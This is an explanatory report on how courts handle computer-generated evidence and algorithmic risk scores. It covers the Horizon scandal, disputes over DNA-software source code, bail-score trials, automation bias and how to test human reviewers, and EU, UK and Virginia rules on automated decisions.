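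The Lords debated Amendment 21 on 10 March 2026. Liberal Democrats supported it, and Lord Keen, for the Conservatives, agreed that the presumption should be removed and complained that the government had had long enough to act, according to Parallel Parliament. Lord Arbuthnot, another veteran of the Horizon campaign, described a letter from Levitt about other countries. In France, digital evidence must be shown to be reliable and unaltered. German systems have to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory procedure. Arbuthnot pointed out that courts in those countries still functioned. The comparison is encouraging but inexact, since French and German judges do much more of the investigating themselves.

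According to Parallel Parliament, Arbuthnot said he had left a meeting with Levitt under the impression that she was determined to deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run cases, rather than through an Act. Chakrabarti warned that "the devil will be in the detail", but she trusted Levitt to continue and withdrew the second amendment as well.

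In the same debate, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, had asked how somebody could contest a computer's evidence without proper access to the system that produced it. Arbuthnot asked whether civil courts would get new rules too.

### A draft about something else

The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) describes the draft as rules "to encourage compliance with existing statutory conditions for admissibility" of computer hearsay. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record that members discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer was working. They approved the draft, with adjustments, for ministers to show to the peers who had spoken.

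The existing conditions are in sections 117 and 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003. Section 117 lets a court admit business records if the person who supplied the information probably knew it first-hand. Where a machine-generated statement depends on information from a person, section 129 requires proof that the information was accurate. Both conditions concern what people put into the computer. Section 129 expressly leaves unchanged the presumption that a mechanical device was properly set.

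This would do little in a case like Misra's, because a subpostmaster could enter every sale correctly and Horizon could still get the total wrong. For a face match, proof of the input might establish that the photograph came from the shop's camera and that the police database had the right name on the matching picture, but it would not show how often the software wrongly matches photographs of different people.

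The draft has not become law. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), most of which took effect on 5 October, amend Part 18 and then Part 24, leaving unchanged Part 20, which contains the hearsay rules. The presumption therefore survived both amendments and the first set of new rules that followed. Changing the rules alone may never remove it, because it is part of the common law and the committee has accepted that its rules can't decide whether expert evidence is admissible.

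### Matching the scrutiny to the system

Lawal and colleagues proposed a way to avoid choosing between proof in every case and proof in none. They would put the burden on the prosecution and sort software into three tiers, with the closest scrutiny for systems that are complex, hard to see into and unregulated:

1. complex probabilistic systems;
2. semi-automated technologies;
3. regulated, rule-based devices.

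A program that interprets DNA mixtures would fall into the first tier and an approved breathalyser into the third. These tiers account for the breathalyser better than the ministry's distinction between recording and generating does, and courts would not have to hear from an engineer in every drink-driving case.

Horizon is hard to assign to a tier. It followed fixed rules and calculated no probabilities, so a court might have thought it a simple adding machine, but it was a huge system with many faults, and no regulator had approved it. If tiers were based on complexity alone, Horizon could therefore have received too little scrutiny. Courts should also ask who controls the evidence of faults, and apply more scrutiny when the prosecutor or its supplier does.

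Limiting reform to cases that rest solely or mainly on a computer, as Levitt suggests, leaves a different gap. Police often follow a face match with a photo line-up, and the prosecutor then relies on the witness. The case formally rests on the witness's identification, even though software chose the face that the witness saw. A New Jersey court dealt with this situation in 2023.

### Three American cases

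American defendants have mostly fought over DNA software. TrueAllele, sold by Cybergenetics, does much the same job as STRmix. In State v. Pickett (2021), New Jersey prosecutors wanted to use its results against a man accused of a fatal shooting. The defence asked for the source code to prepare for a hearing on whether the program was reliable enough for its results to be admitted.

Cybergenetics replied that the code was a trade secret. It also argued that reading the code would be pointless, because a reviewer who managed ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years to get through about 170,000 lines. It would let an expert inspect the code only if the expert took notes by hand and accepted liability of $1 million for leaking anything.

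The appeals court ordered access under a protective order, which limits who may see the material and what they may do with it. The order covered the code and the records of its development, including test results, bug reports and change logs. An expert can use these records to go straight to the parts of the program that have caused trouble, which largely answers the point about eight and a half years.

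The judges had examples of what a reviewer might find, even in programs that laboratories had validated. In 2016 a federal judge let a defence expert read the code of the Forensic Statistical Tool, a DNA program that New York City's laboratory had written. The expert found that it dropped some data from its calculations in a way that users might not have known about. A coding mistake in STRmix affected 60 cases in Queensland, Australia.

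The next year, in People v. Wakefield (2022), New York's highest court ruled against a murder defendant who had challenged the use of TrueAllele. The Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution gives the accused the right to confront the witnesses against them, and he argued that the source code was in effect the witness, since it had produced the statement that linked him to the crime. The court held that code is not a witness in that sense. TrueAllele's creator, Mark Perlin, had testified, and the defence had been able to question him.

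These two decisions can be reconciled because they concern different rights. Wakefield concerned the right to question a witness, which a defendant can't use to obtain documents, while Pickett concerned the right to material needed to prepare a case. A lawyer who wants the code should therefore ask for it as disclosure, before any hearing on reliability, and explain how an expert would use it.

Perlin was also an unusually good witness, because he had designed the program and could defend its mathematics. A commercial face-matching network may be the work of hundreds of engineers, and there may be no such person to call. Judge Jenny Rivera, who agreed with the result in Wakefield but not with all of the reasoning, was troubled by how much of the support for TrueAllele came from people with a stake in it.

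### The other faces on the list

State v. Arteaga (2023) began with an armed robbery in West New York, New Jersey. A state intelligence centre searched for the robber's face and found no match. Detectives then sent the video to the New York police, whose search returned Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Witnesses picked him from photographs.

The defence wanted to know which system the police had used, its error rate, what they had done to the image, who had run the search and which other candidates had come up. Prosecutors argued that the match was only a lead and that they would rely on the witnesses. The appeals court ordered disclosure anyway, because the information could help the defence attack the investigation and suggest that somebody else was guilty.

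That is a better approach than asking whether the prosecutor plans to mention the software. A witness who picks out a lookalike adds little to a match, and the jury can't allow for this unless it knows how police found the suspect. The candidate list is also easy to hand over and contains no trade secrets. If Arteaga was eighth on it, a defence investigator would naturally start with the seven people above him. Police can't disclose a list they haven't kept, which is another reason to require them to save it.

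### Trade secrets and protective orders

Companies have an interest in secrecy because a rival could copy years of work from a leaked program, and a firm that expects this may stop selling to laboratories. In civil cases between competitors, judges routinely protect such material. But a defendant who faces prison is not a competitor, and the prosecution chose to rely on the product. STRmix's developers already let defence experts inspect its code under a confidentiality agreement, so a company can allow access and still sell DNA software. Judges don't always require access, though. In 2016, Eric Loomis, a Wisconsin defendant, lost a challenge to a sentencing score whose workings were secret.

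A typical protective order names the people who may see the code, forbids them to use it outside the case and keeps any discussion of it out of the public record. This is usually a fair compromise, but it has several limits.

**The terms of access can make the review useless.** An expert who may only read code on a screen can't run it with different settings, which is how people normally look for bugs. A $1 million penalty would also deter most independent academics, however careful they were.

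**A confidentiality order may keep one defendant's findings from others.** The expert who read the New York City program was under such an order until the news organisation ProPublica persuaded the judge to lift it in 2017. Until then, other defendants whom the same program had implicated could not use his findings. An order should at least let an expert report a serious fault to the laboratory and to lawyers in other affected cases.

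A legal aid lawyer who wins access to 170,000 lines of code still needs money to hire a programmer to read it. Test results, version numbers and error logs cost much less to examine, so the defence should usually ask for those first and use them to explain why it needs the code.

A police force that rents a face-matching service may never have seen its code or training data. A commentator on Mondaq notes that suppliers of disclosure software may also treat its training data and ranking methods as commercially sensitive.

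Police can prevent the last problem by buying a system only if the supplier agrees to give defence experts the error logs, the version history and a working copy to test. If the supplier later refuses, the judge can exclude the output.

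## Checking that the human reviewer really decides

Even a well-tested program makes mistakes, and the usual safeguard is to let a person make the final decision. For example, a judge can disregard a risk score, and a clerk can reject a flag. This protects people only if the reviewer notices wrong outputs and corrects them without overriding too many correct ones. Few courts have measured whether their reviewers do this.

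### Two ways to fail

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own information should lead to a different answer. The opposite failure is unwarranted rejection, in which a reviewer overrules a correct output, perhaps because they distrust software or because an irrelevant detail of the case stood out. Reducing one failure can increase the other. If a court tells its staff to be more sceptical of a program, they may correct more of the program's errors but also reject more of its correct outputs.

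Suppose a program gives 1,000 yes-or-no outputs, and 100 of them are wrong. Reviewers look at all 1,000 and change 12, ten of them correctly. The override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change, is 1.2%. The program's owner could cite that rate as evidence that the program is accurate, and a critic could cite it as evidence that the reviewers approve everything. To judge who is right, we also need to know what share of the errors the reviewers corrected. Here they corrected only 10%, missing 90 errors and introducing two new ones.

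Two other groups of reviewers might have handled the same outputs like this:

| Outputs changed | Override rate | Errors caught, out of 100 | Right outputs spoiled | Wrong outputs after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.2% | 10 | 2 | 92 |
| 80 | 8% | 70 | 10 | 40 |
| 120 | 12% | 60 | 60 | 100 |

The reviewers in the last row caught six times as many errors as the reviewers in the first row, but the number of wrong outputs was the same after their review as before it.

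The reviewers in the first row can recognize errors, because 12 changes made at random would have been correct only about once. They probably examined too few outputs closely, so they need more time. The reviewers in the last row need better information or training.

### What a bail or sentencing score contains

Researchers have studied this problem most closely with risk scores, which forecast whether a defendant will miss court or commit another crime. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), by Kosuke Imai and colleagues, describes the Public Safety Assessment, a bail score developed with funding from the philanthropic foundation Arnold Ventures. The assessment uses the defendant's age and criminal history, mainly earlier convictions and missed court dates, and leaves out race and gender. It gives separate scores from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing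 court and the risk of a new crime, plus a yes-or-no flag for violent crime.

A separate formula combines these scores with local policy to recommend bail conditions. The recommendation therefore depends partly on how much risk the county is willing to tolerate, so a judge could accept the forecast and still have good reason to reject the recommendation.

COMPAS, a tool that some states use at sentencing, draws on the defendant's criminal file and an interview. It shows the risk of pretrial, general and violent reoffending as three bars on a scale of one to ten, and separately assesses needs such as housing or treatment. A defendant who is young and unemployed, was first arrested at an early age and has failed on supervision will score medium or high for risk of violence even without a violent offence on record.

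These tools predict better than chance, but not by much. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) cites a review of six pretrial tools that scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a common measure of ranking. A score of 0.70 means that if we pick one defendant who went on to offend and one who did not, the tool will have ranked the offender as riskier about 70% of the time. A coin toss would score 0.50. A judge should therefore expect many wrong forecasts.

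### What Loomis allowed

The leading American decision on sentencing scores is the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee an officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool, rated him high-risk on all three of its measures. The trial judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk score, and imposed sentences that included six years of confinement.

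Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score whose workings were secret, and that it judged him by what other people had done. The justices upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use COMPAS:

| A judge may use the score to help | A judge may not use the score to |
|---|---|
| divert a low-risk offender from prison | determine whether to imprison someone |
| assess whether an offender can live safely under supervision | settle that question by itself |
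| set the conditions of probation or supervision | determine how severe the sentence is |

The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any presentence report that contains a COMPAS score must warn the judge that:

- the company has kept secret how it weighs the factors;
- the score identifies groups of high-risk offenders, and can't pick out a particular high-risk individual;
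- some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately classifies minority offenders as high-risk;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has validated it for Wisconsin; and
- its designers meant it for decisions by the corrections department, such as treatment and parole.

The court said that officials should update the warnings as new research appears.

The first row of the table is hard to apply. If a judge keeps one offender out of prison because of a low score, a similar offender with a high score may go to prison because theirs wasn't low. The warnings are accurate, but a judge can't tell from them how much to discount a score of eight.

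Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. An outside observer can't tell which a judge has done. The trial judge said after sentencing that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without the score. That may well be true, but the judge had already seen the score, so nobody, including the judge, could check. Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. This would give an appeal court more to examine, but a judge can write a sincere explanation without knowing how much the score affected the sentence.

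### The Dane County trial

Researchers in Dane County, Wisconsin, measured how much a score affected commissioners' decisions by withholding it from half of the hearings. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the county ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment at first hearings after arrest. Commissioners, who are court officials, chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without paying. Court staff numbered the cases in order of arrival and used the number to determine whether the commissioner received the score.

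Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases, about 40% of the total. Their counts give these percentages:

| | Score withheld | Score provided |
|---|---|---|
| Decision agreed with the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail where the tool recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Cash bail where the tool recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
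| Cash bail in all cases | 25% | 26% |

Commissioners agreed with the tool's recommendation 75.5% of the time when they had seen it and 70% of the time when they had not, so seeing it raised agreement by less than six percentage points. An auditor who knew only the 75.5% might wrongly conclude that they had deferred to the tool in three cases out of four. The two figures are easy to confuse, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give 70% as the rate for judges who had the recommendation.

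The score also changed who had to pay bail much more than it changed how many people had to pay. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in the accuracy of bail decisions. They also did not find that commissioners were better at overruling the tool when they could see its recommendation.

The final report, which Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) summarise in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, found much the same. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, the share who received signature bonds fell from 58% to 45% when commissioners had the score. But 28% of all defendants whose commissioners had the score faced new criminal charges or arrests, compared with 27% of those whose commissioners did not. The two groups did not differ significantly in missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness either.

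Danser and colleagues suggest two reasons. The score separated high-risk from low-risk people poorly in Dane County, and they estimate that only about 5% of those arrested would have behaved differently under a different bail decision. If that is right, even perfect reviewers could have improved the results only slightly. The trial is good evidence that commissioners deferred a little, but weaker evidence about what would happen with a better score or a decision that had more effect.

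From January 2020, four years before the final report, commissioners would receive the score for every eligible defendant in custody, according to a county memo (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*). They may respond to the score differently now that they see it in all of these cases. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate how a trial's result could shift if judges' responses depend on how many of their cases come with a score.

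### When judges overrule the recommendation

Wisconsin's corrections department told its staff to expect to disagree with a risk score in about 10% of cases. Staff could disagree that often and still override the wrong scores. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines whether overrides are any good, using 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

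The economists compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of them miss court or are arrested again. If only 14 of the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have done so, the judge is worse than the algorithm at telling who is risky. The release rate must be the same because a lenient judge may be accepting more risk rather than misjudging it.

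Nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less by chance, and some judges released many more people than others. Angelova and colleagues could therefore estimate how often detained defendants would have committed misconduct by comparing the misconduct of people released by strict and lenient judges who had similar defendants.

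They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. On average, the overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The results were similar when the economists counted only missed court dates, which depend less on where police make arrests.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so their override rates would not have identified them. They seem to have done better because of how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges placed more importance on mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker ones placed more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges put too much weight on out-of-state addresses.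 They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release.

The judges usually decided from a written report before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes. The study therefore shows how well judges overruled an algorithm when working from a written report. A judge who had time to question the defendant might do better.

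In Dane County, by contrast, the tool's recommendations were less accurate than the commissioners' decisions. The recommendations were harsher, and following them would have meant cash bail for many more people who would have behaved well without it. The two findings are compatible because a tool can rank defendants well but have a threshold that is too strict, and a comparison at the same release rate removes the effect of the threshold. The mid-Atlantic city had also developed its score from local cases, and the score predicted misconduct well there.

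Unwarranted rejection was therefore the bigger problem among the mid-Atlantic judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi similarly found little evidence that judges rely too much on risk scores, and cite a study of sentencing in Virginia in which the influence of the recommendations declined over time. These findings are only mildly reassuring about other reviewers, because judges are used to trusting their own opinion of a defendant, while someone who approves hundreds of traffic-camera photographs a day may not form an opinion before seeing the software's result.

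### An experiment with law students

Reviewers may do better if they can check the machine's answer against a document. When a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, a court can order payment by default, but only if the claim meets certain legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues audited 188 debt cases in which a Los Angeles court had granted default judgments. About 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment, and in 10% the creditor had asked for too much.

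The researchers then trained 66 law students to review these cases and gave a randomly chosen group of them a language-model assistant. For each requirement, the assistant indicated whether the claim met it and quoted the relevant page. The students who had the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster.

Students who used the assistant caught most of its mistakes. They also accepted some wrong answers on requirements that students without the assistant had judged correctly, which is consistent with automation bias. Worledge and colleagues could see this only by comparing the two groups, because a student who accepts a wrong answer might have made the same mistake alone.

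The assistant helped less with serious defects than it did on average. In the eleven reviews involving a defect that should have blocked the judgment, students rejected eight claims without the assistant and nine with it. When the defect was a gap in the proof of who owned the debt, both groups missed three out of six. The assistant was much more useful for spotting creditors who had asked for too much. Students found 17 of 18 such cases with it and 11 without it. These numbers are small, but they are a good reason to report the errors caught separately for each kind of defect.

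The participants were also students, who had up to ten minutes per case. The court's staff have more experience but average about four minutes per case, so they have less time to open the page that the assistant quotes.

### Does a human reviewer make a bad system look safe?

The legal and technology scholar Ben Green thinks that governments rely too heavily on human review. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. He also thinks the policies make matters worse by legitimising flawed systems. An agency can answer complaints about its software by pointing to the employee who makes the final decision, and can blame that employee when something goes wrong.

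*Loomis* gives Green's argument some support. Nobody had validated COMPAS for Wisconsin, and its weights were secret. The justices dealt with both problems largely by warning trial judges and trusting them to use the score sensibly. Green would instead require an agency, before it starts using an algorithm, to justify using it at all and then to show evidence that its reviewers can oversee it.

The law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price are more hopeful. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), they argue that lawmakers often add a person to a system without deciding what the person is for. A reviewer might be there to correct errors, explain the decision to the person it affects, slow things down or take responsibility. Correcting errors requires time, independent information and the power to change the result, while a reviewer who is meant to treat a defendant with respect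 needs to meet the defendant. Crootof and colleagues want the law to specify the reviewer's role and provide what it requires.

In the override study, most of the judges made the results worse, as Green would expect, but a few improved on the algorithm by using information it didn't have, which suggests that the right person can do the job. Green has the better argument about who should have to prove that reviewers are doing it. An agency that presents human review as a safeguard against errors should be able to say what share of the errors its reviewers catch.

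### How to test a reviewer

The law has its own definitions of meaningful human involvement, but a court or agency can also test its reviewers directly:

1. **Record a first judgment.** In a random sample of cases, the reviewer writes down a provisional answer before seeing the machine's, and then a final one. The differences show how often the machine changed the reviewer's mind. The trial judge in *Loomis* could have pointed to such a note. A sample is enough, since doing this every time would be slow, and people may cling to an answer once they have written it down.
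2. **Plant errors.** Someone mixes known wrong outputs with the real ones, counts how many the reviewer catches, and removes the rest before they can affect anyone. If reviewers catch 10 out of 100, the margin of error is about six percentage points, so they are clearly missing most of them. The planted errors should be as subtle as real ones and rare enough that reviewers don't start looking for them.
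3. **Have a second person review a sample blind.** This person sees neither the machine's answer nor the first reviewer's. As with discarded documents in disclosure, the sample must include outputs that the first reviewer approved. In the example of 1,000 outputs, a sample of 200 from the 988 that reviewers left alone would contain about 18 errors, which suggests that roughly 90 got through.
4. **Measure the time spent on each item.** The Los Angeles files average about 55 pages, so four minutes allows less than five seconds a page. Speed alone doesn't prove carelessness, as the students with the assistant were both faster and more accurate. But it can reveal approvals that came too quickly for anyone to have read the file.
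5. **Ask for reasons.** A reviewer who departs from the output should say what the machine did not know or got wrong. Reviewers should also explain a random sample of approvals, because if only departures require paperwork, approving everything becomes the easy option.
6. **Check that the reviewer is really free to depart.** A written power to overrule the machine is not enough if using it gets people into trouble.

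Second reviewers make mistakes too. The research assistants who audited the Los Angeles cases followed detailed instructions, but they agreed with each other only 88% of the time on one requirement. Worledge and colleagues therefore used three people per case and took the majority answer.

Risk scores are harder to test because a forecast has no answer that a reviewer can look up. If a defendant with a high score is released and commits no crime, the forecast may still have been reasonable. But a court can plant a mistake in the information behind the score, such as a wrong age or another person's convictions. Loomis's report listed 21 questions and answers about his record, including 12 earlier arrests, and a careful judge could compare these with the court file. The court should use closed cases for this test so that a fake score puts nobody at risk of detention.

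Finding out whether judges are right to overrule accurate scores requires a comparison over many cases, like the one in the override study. Planted mistakes won't show this. *Local validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota* (Zottola, Desmarais and Chen, 2025) advised the county to clarify its override procedures and monitor how overrides affect decisions. A court that keeps records of its overrides and their effects can at least make the comparison later.

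The freedom to depart from a recommendation is the easiest item on the list to overlook, since nearly every system formally grants it. In Kentucky, judges received bail recommendations in some cases but not in others. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, explains that adding the recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the risk predictions stayed the same. The economist Alex Albright, who carried out the study, found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright attributes this to recommendations making mistakes less damaging to the judge. If a released defendant commits a crime, only a judge who followed the recommendation can cite it in their defense.

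Elections can have a similar effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before an election, judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. The rate at which they followed these recommendations returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed.

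A court should ask whether reviewers who disagree with the machine need a supervisor's signature, whether the extra time counts against their targets, and whether anyone has ever criticised a reviewer for approving a wrong output. If managers investigate mistakes only when a reviewer has overruled the machine, a sensible reviewer will learn to approve its outputs.

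## Which decisions the law keeps for a person

A court can test whether its reviewers really decide, and for some decisions the law requires that they do. If a machine has effectively made one of these decisions, it may be unlawful even if the answer was right. Four questions, in this order, usually show where a particular use of a classifier stands:

1. Does the output settle someone's rights, or effectively determine them?
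2. If so, does a law reserve that decision to a person?
3. Does an exception apply?
4. What safeguards must the person affected receive?

The law does not reserve most triage for a person, because sorting documents does not decide anyone's rights. The hard cases are those in which a person signs a decision that a score has already determined.

### The European rule

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, applies to a decision about a person that rests solely on automated processing and has legal effects for that person or affects them in a similarly significant way. The processing need not involve AI, so a spreadsheet formula could be enough.

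Such a decision is lawful only if:

- the organisation needs it to enter into or perform a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards; or
- the person has explicitly consented.

Under the first and third exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records or biometric data used to identify someone by their face.

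A court that wants software to decide cases by itself will usually need the second exception, a statute that permits it. The court has no contract with the people who appear before it, and a defendant who consents in order to get out of a cell has little real choice.

The GDPR does not cover police or criminal courts when they investigate, prosecute or punish crimes. A separate EU directive from 2016 applies a similar prohibition to them, unless the law authorises the decision and guarantees at least a right to human intervention. The GDPR does cover civil courts, but data protection regulators may not supervise judicial work, so a litigant would normally have to raise a breach on appeal.

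### When a score is the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a lender negative information about a woman known as OQ, and the lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA told OQ her score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the organisation that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the duty to explain the score would fall on the bank and not on the agency, though only the agency has the information. The CJEU also held that Article 22 is a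 prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, notes that the judges relied on the German court's description of how banks behave. The next case may therefore depend on evidence about how people use a particular score. In the Dane County bail trial, for example, seeing a recommendation for cash bail made commissioners only nine percentage points more likely to impose it. European law does not apply there, but a score with so little influence would be hard to describe as the decision.

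Suppose instead that judges detained 98% of defendants with high scores, but only 60% of similar defendants whose scores they had not seen. The score would then determine the outcome in many cases, even though judges signed the orders. The CJEU had only the equivalent of the first figure, but a court should use both figures when it can get them.

### What counts as an explanation

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer known as CK a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, which contradicted the result.

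In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (2025), the CJEU held that CK was entitled to know the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted the company to disclose its mathematical formula. The CJEU thought that neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough by itself. The company might instead tell her how far different data would have changed the result. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation is meant to let the person understand and challenge the decision.

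For a bail score, an explanation of this kind might read, "Without the missed court date in 2019, your score would have been 3 instead of 5." A defendant who was in hospital that day, or whose file contains somebody else's record, would know what to dispute. But the explanation doesn't show whether people who score 5 really miss court more often, so the defence still needs validation studies.

A company that wants to protect trade secrets must give the disputed information to the court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see. A national law can't automatically deny access whenever a company claims secrecy. Eric Loomis would have been better off under this rule, since the Wisconsin judges upheld his sentence even though no one in the case had seen how COMPAS weighed its factors.

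Article 22 may change but has not yet. The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, and the digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that they would make Article 22 weaker than a prohibition with limited exceptions. By March 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to have dropped the change from its draft, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council announced on 21 October that it had agreed its position (*Digital rulebook*, 2026), but negotiations must wait until the European Parliament agrees its own, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

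### Britain allows more

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 in British law, with the main changes taking effect on 5 February 2026. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Data protection and electronic privacy reform* (2026), sums up the change as a move from "can't, unless…" to "can, so long as…".

| | EU, Article 22 | UK, general rule | UK, police and other criminal justice bodies |
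|---|---|---|---|
| Solely automated decisions | Prohibited, with three exceptions | Generally allowed, with safeguards | Generally allowed, with safeguards |
| Effects covered | Legal or similarly significant | The same | Only adverse ones |
| Sensitive data | Explicit consent, or a law serving a substantial public interest | Explicit consent, or a contract or law together with a substantial public interest | Explicit consent, or a law that requires or authorises the decision |
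| Safeguards | Human intervention and a chance to comment and contest | The same, plus information about the decision | As in the general rule, but with exemptions |

A police force is exempt from offering these safeguards if, for example, doing so would prejudice an investigation. But a person must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, and their involvement must be meaningful.

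Under the British rules, a decision is solely automated only if no person was meaningfully involved. The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone deciding whether a person's involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's traits or likely behaviour. Goldenfein (2019) points out in *The Profiling Potential of Computer Vision and the Challenge of Computational Empiricism* that the European definition of profiling includes classifying people, even if no discrimination follows.

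A minister can also, with Parliament's approval, make regulations about which kinds of human involvement count. Under the looser rule for the intelligence services, a person need only have had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision. Since Parliament chose different words for everyone else, an unused power to overrule the software should not be enough for a police force. The force would have a much stronger case if it could show how often its reviewers catch errors planted to test them.

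Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new rules are not retroactive, so someone challenging a decision from January 2026 still relies on the old Article 22. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, began consulting on guidance on 31 March. British courts may take account of SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet but do not have to follow them, because the CJEU decided both after Britain left the EU.

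### AI that assists a judge

The EU's AI Act regulates the tool more than the decision. It classes AI as high-risk if a court uses it to help research or interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to the facts of a case. There are exceptions for systems that do not materially influence the outcome and that only:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories;
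- improve something a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter;
- detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless someone properly reviews it; or
- do preparatory work, such as indexing or translating a file.

These exceptions don't apply to systems that profile people, such as software that scores a defendant based on their file. Software that only indexes the file may qualify.

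The Act's preamble adds that the final decision in court "must remain a human-driven activity", but the preamble is not binding, and no article of the Act forbids automated judgments outright. The binding duty is in Article 14, which requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, reject or reverse its output, and stop it. The court that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

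Article 14 also requires two people to separately verify a remote face identification match before anyone acts on it, unless a law considers this disproportionate for police or border work. The second person may catch a careless mistake but does not add independent evidence.

These duties do not apply yet. The rules for high-risk systems in courts were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation took effect six days earlier, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The amended *Article 113* postpones the start to 2 December 2027. The reasons given in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) include delays in writing technical standards and in setting up national arrangements for checking systems.

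The duty to support staff in learning how AI works already applies, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains. A court buying a system now would be wise to put the 2027 requirements in the contract, since oversight is hard to add to a finished product.

The AI Act may not cover simple software, because its definition of AI leaves out programs that only carry out rules written by people. Dane County's bail tool, which adds up points from a fixed table, might therefore not be covered. Article 22 and its equivalent for criminal justice do not exclude such programs.

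### Virginia's human decision-maker

A short Virginia law on criminal justice took effect on 1 July 2025. Its sponsor, Delegate Cliff Hayes, told WVTF that human judgment "must remain central" in decisions about people's liberty (*State legislators wrestled with AI this session*, 2025).

The Code of Virginia's *Artificial Intelligence-Based Tools* chapter requires the judicial officer or other person responsible to make each decision on pre-trial detention or release, prosecution, adjudication, sentencing, probation, parole, correctional supervision and rehabilitation. No such decision may be made "without the involvement of a human decision-maker". The definition of a tool covers any machine-based system or algorithm that analyses data and produces recommendations or predictions, so a points table on a computer would count. A defendant can challenge the use of a tool's recommendation in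 any way the law already permits. The law was still in force in June 2026, according to the Code.

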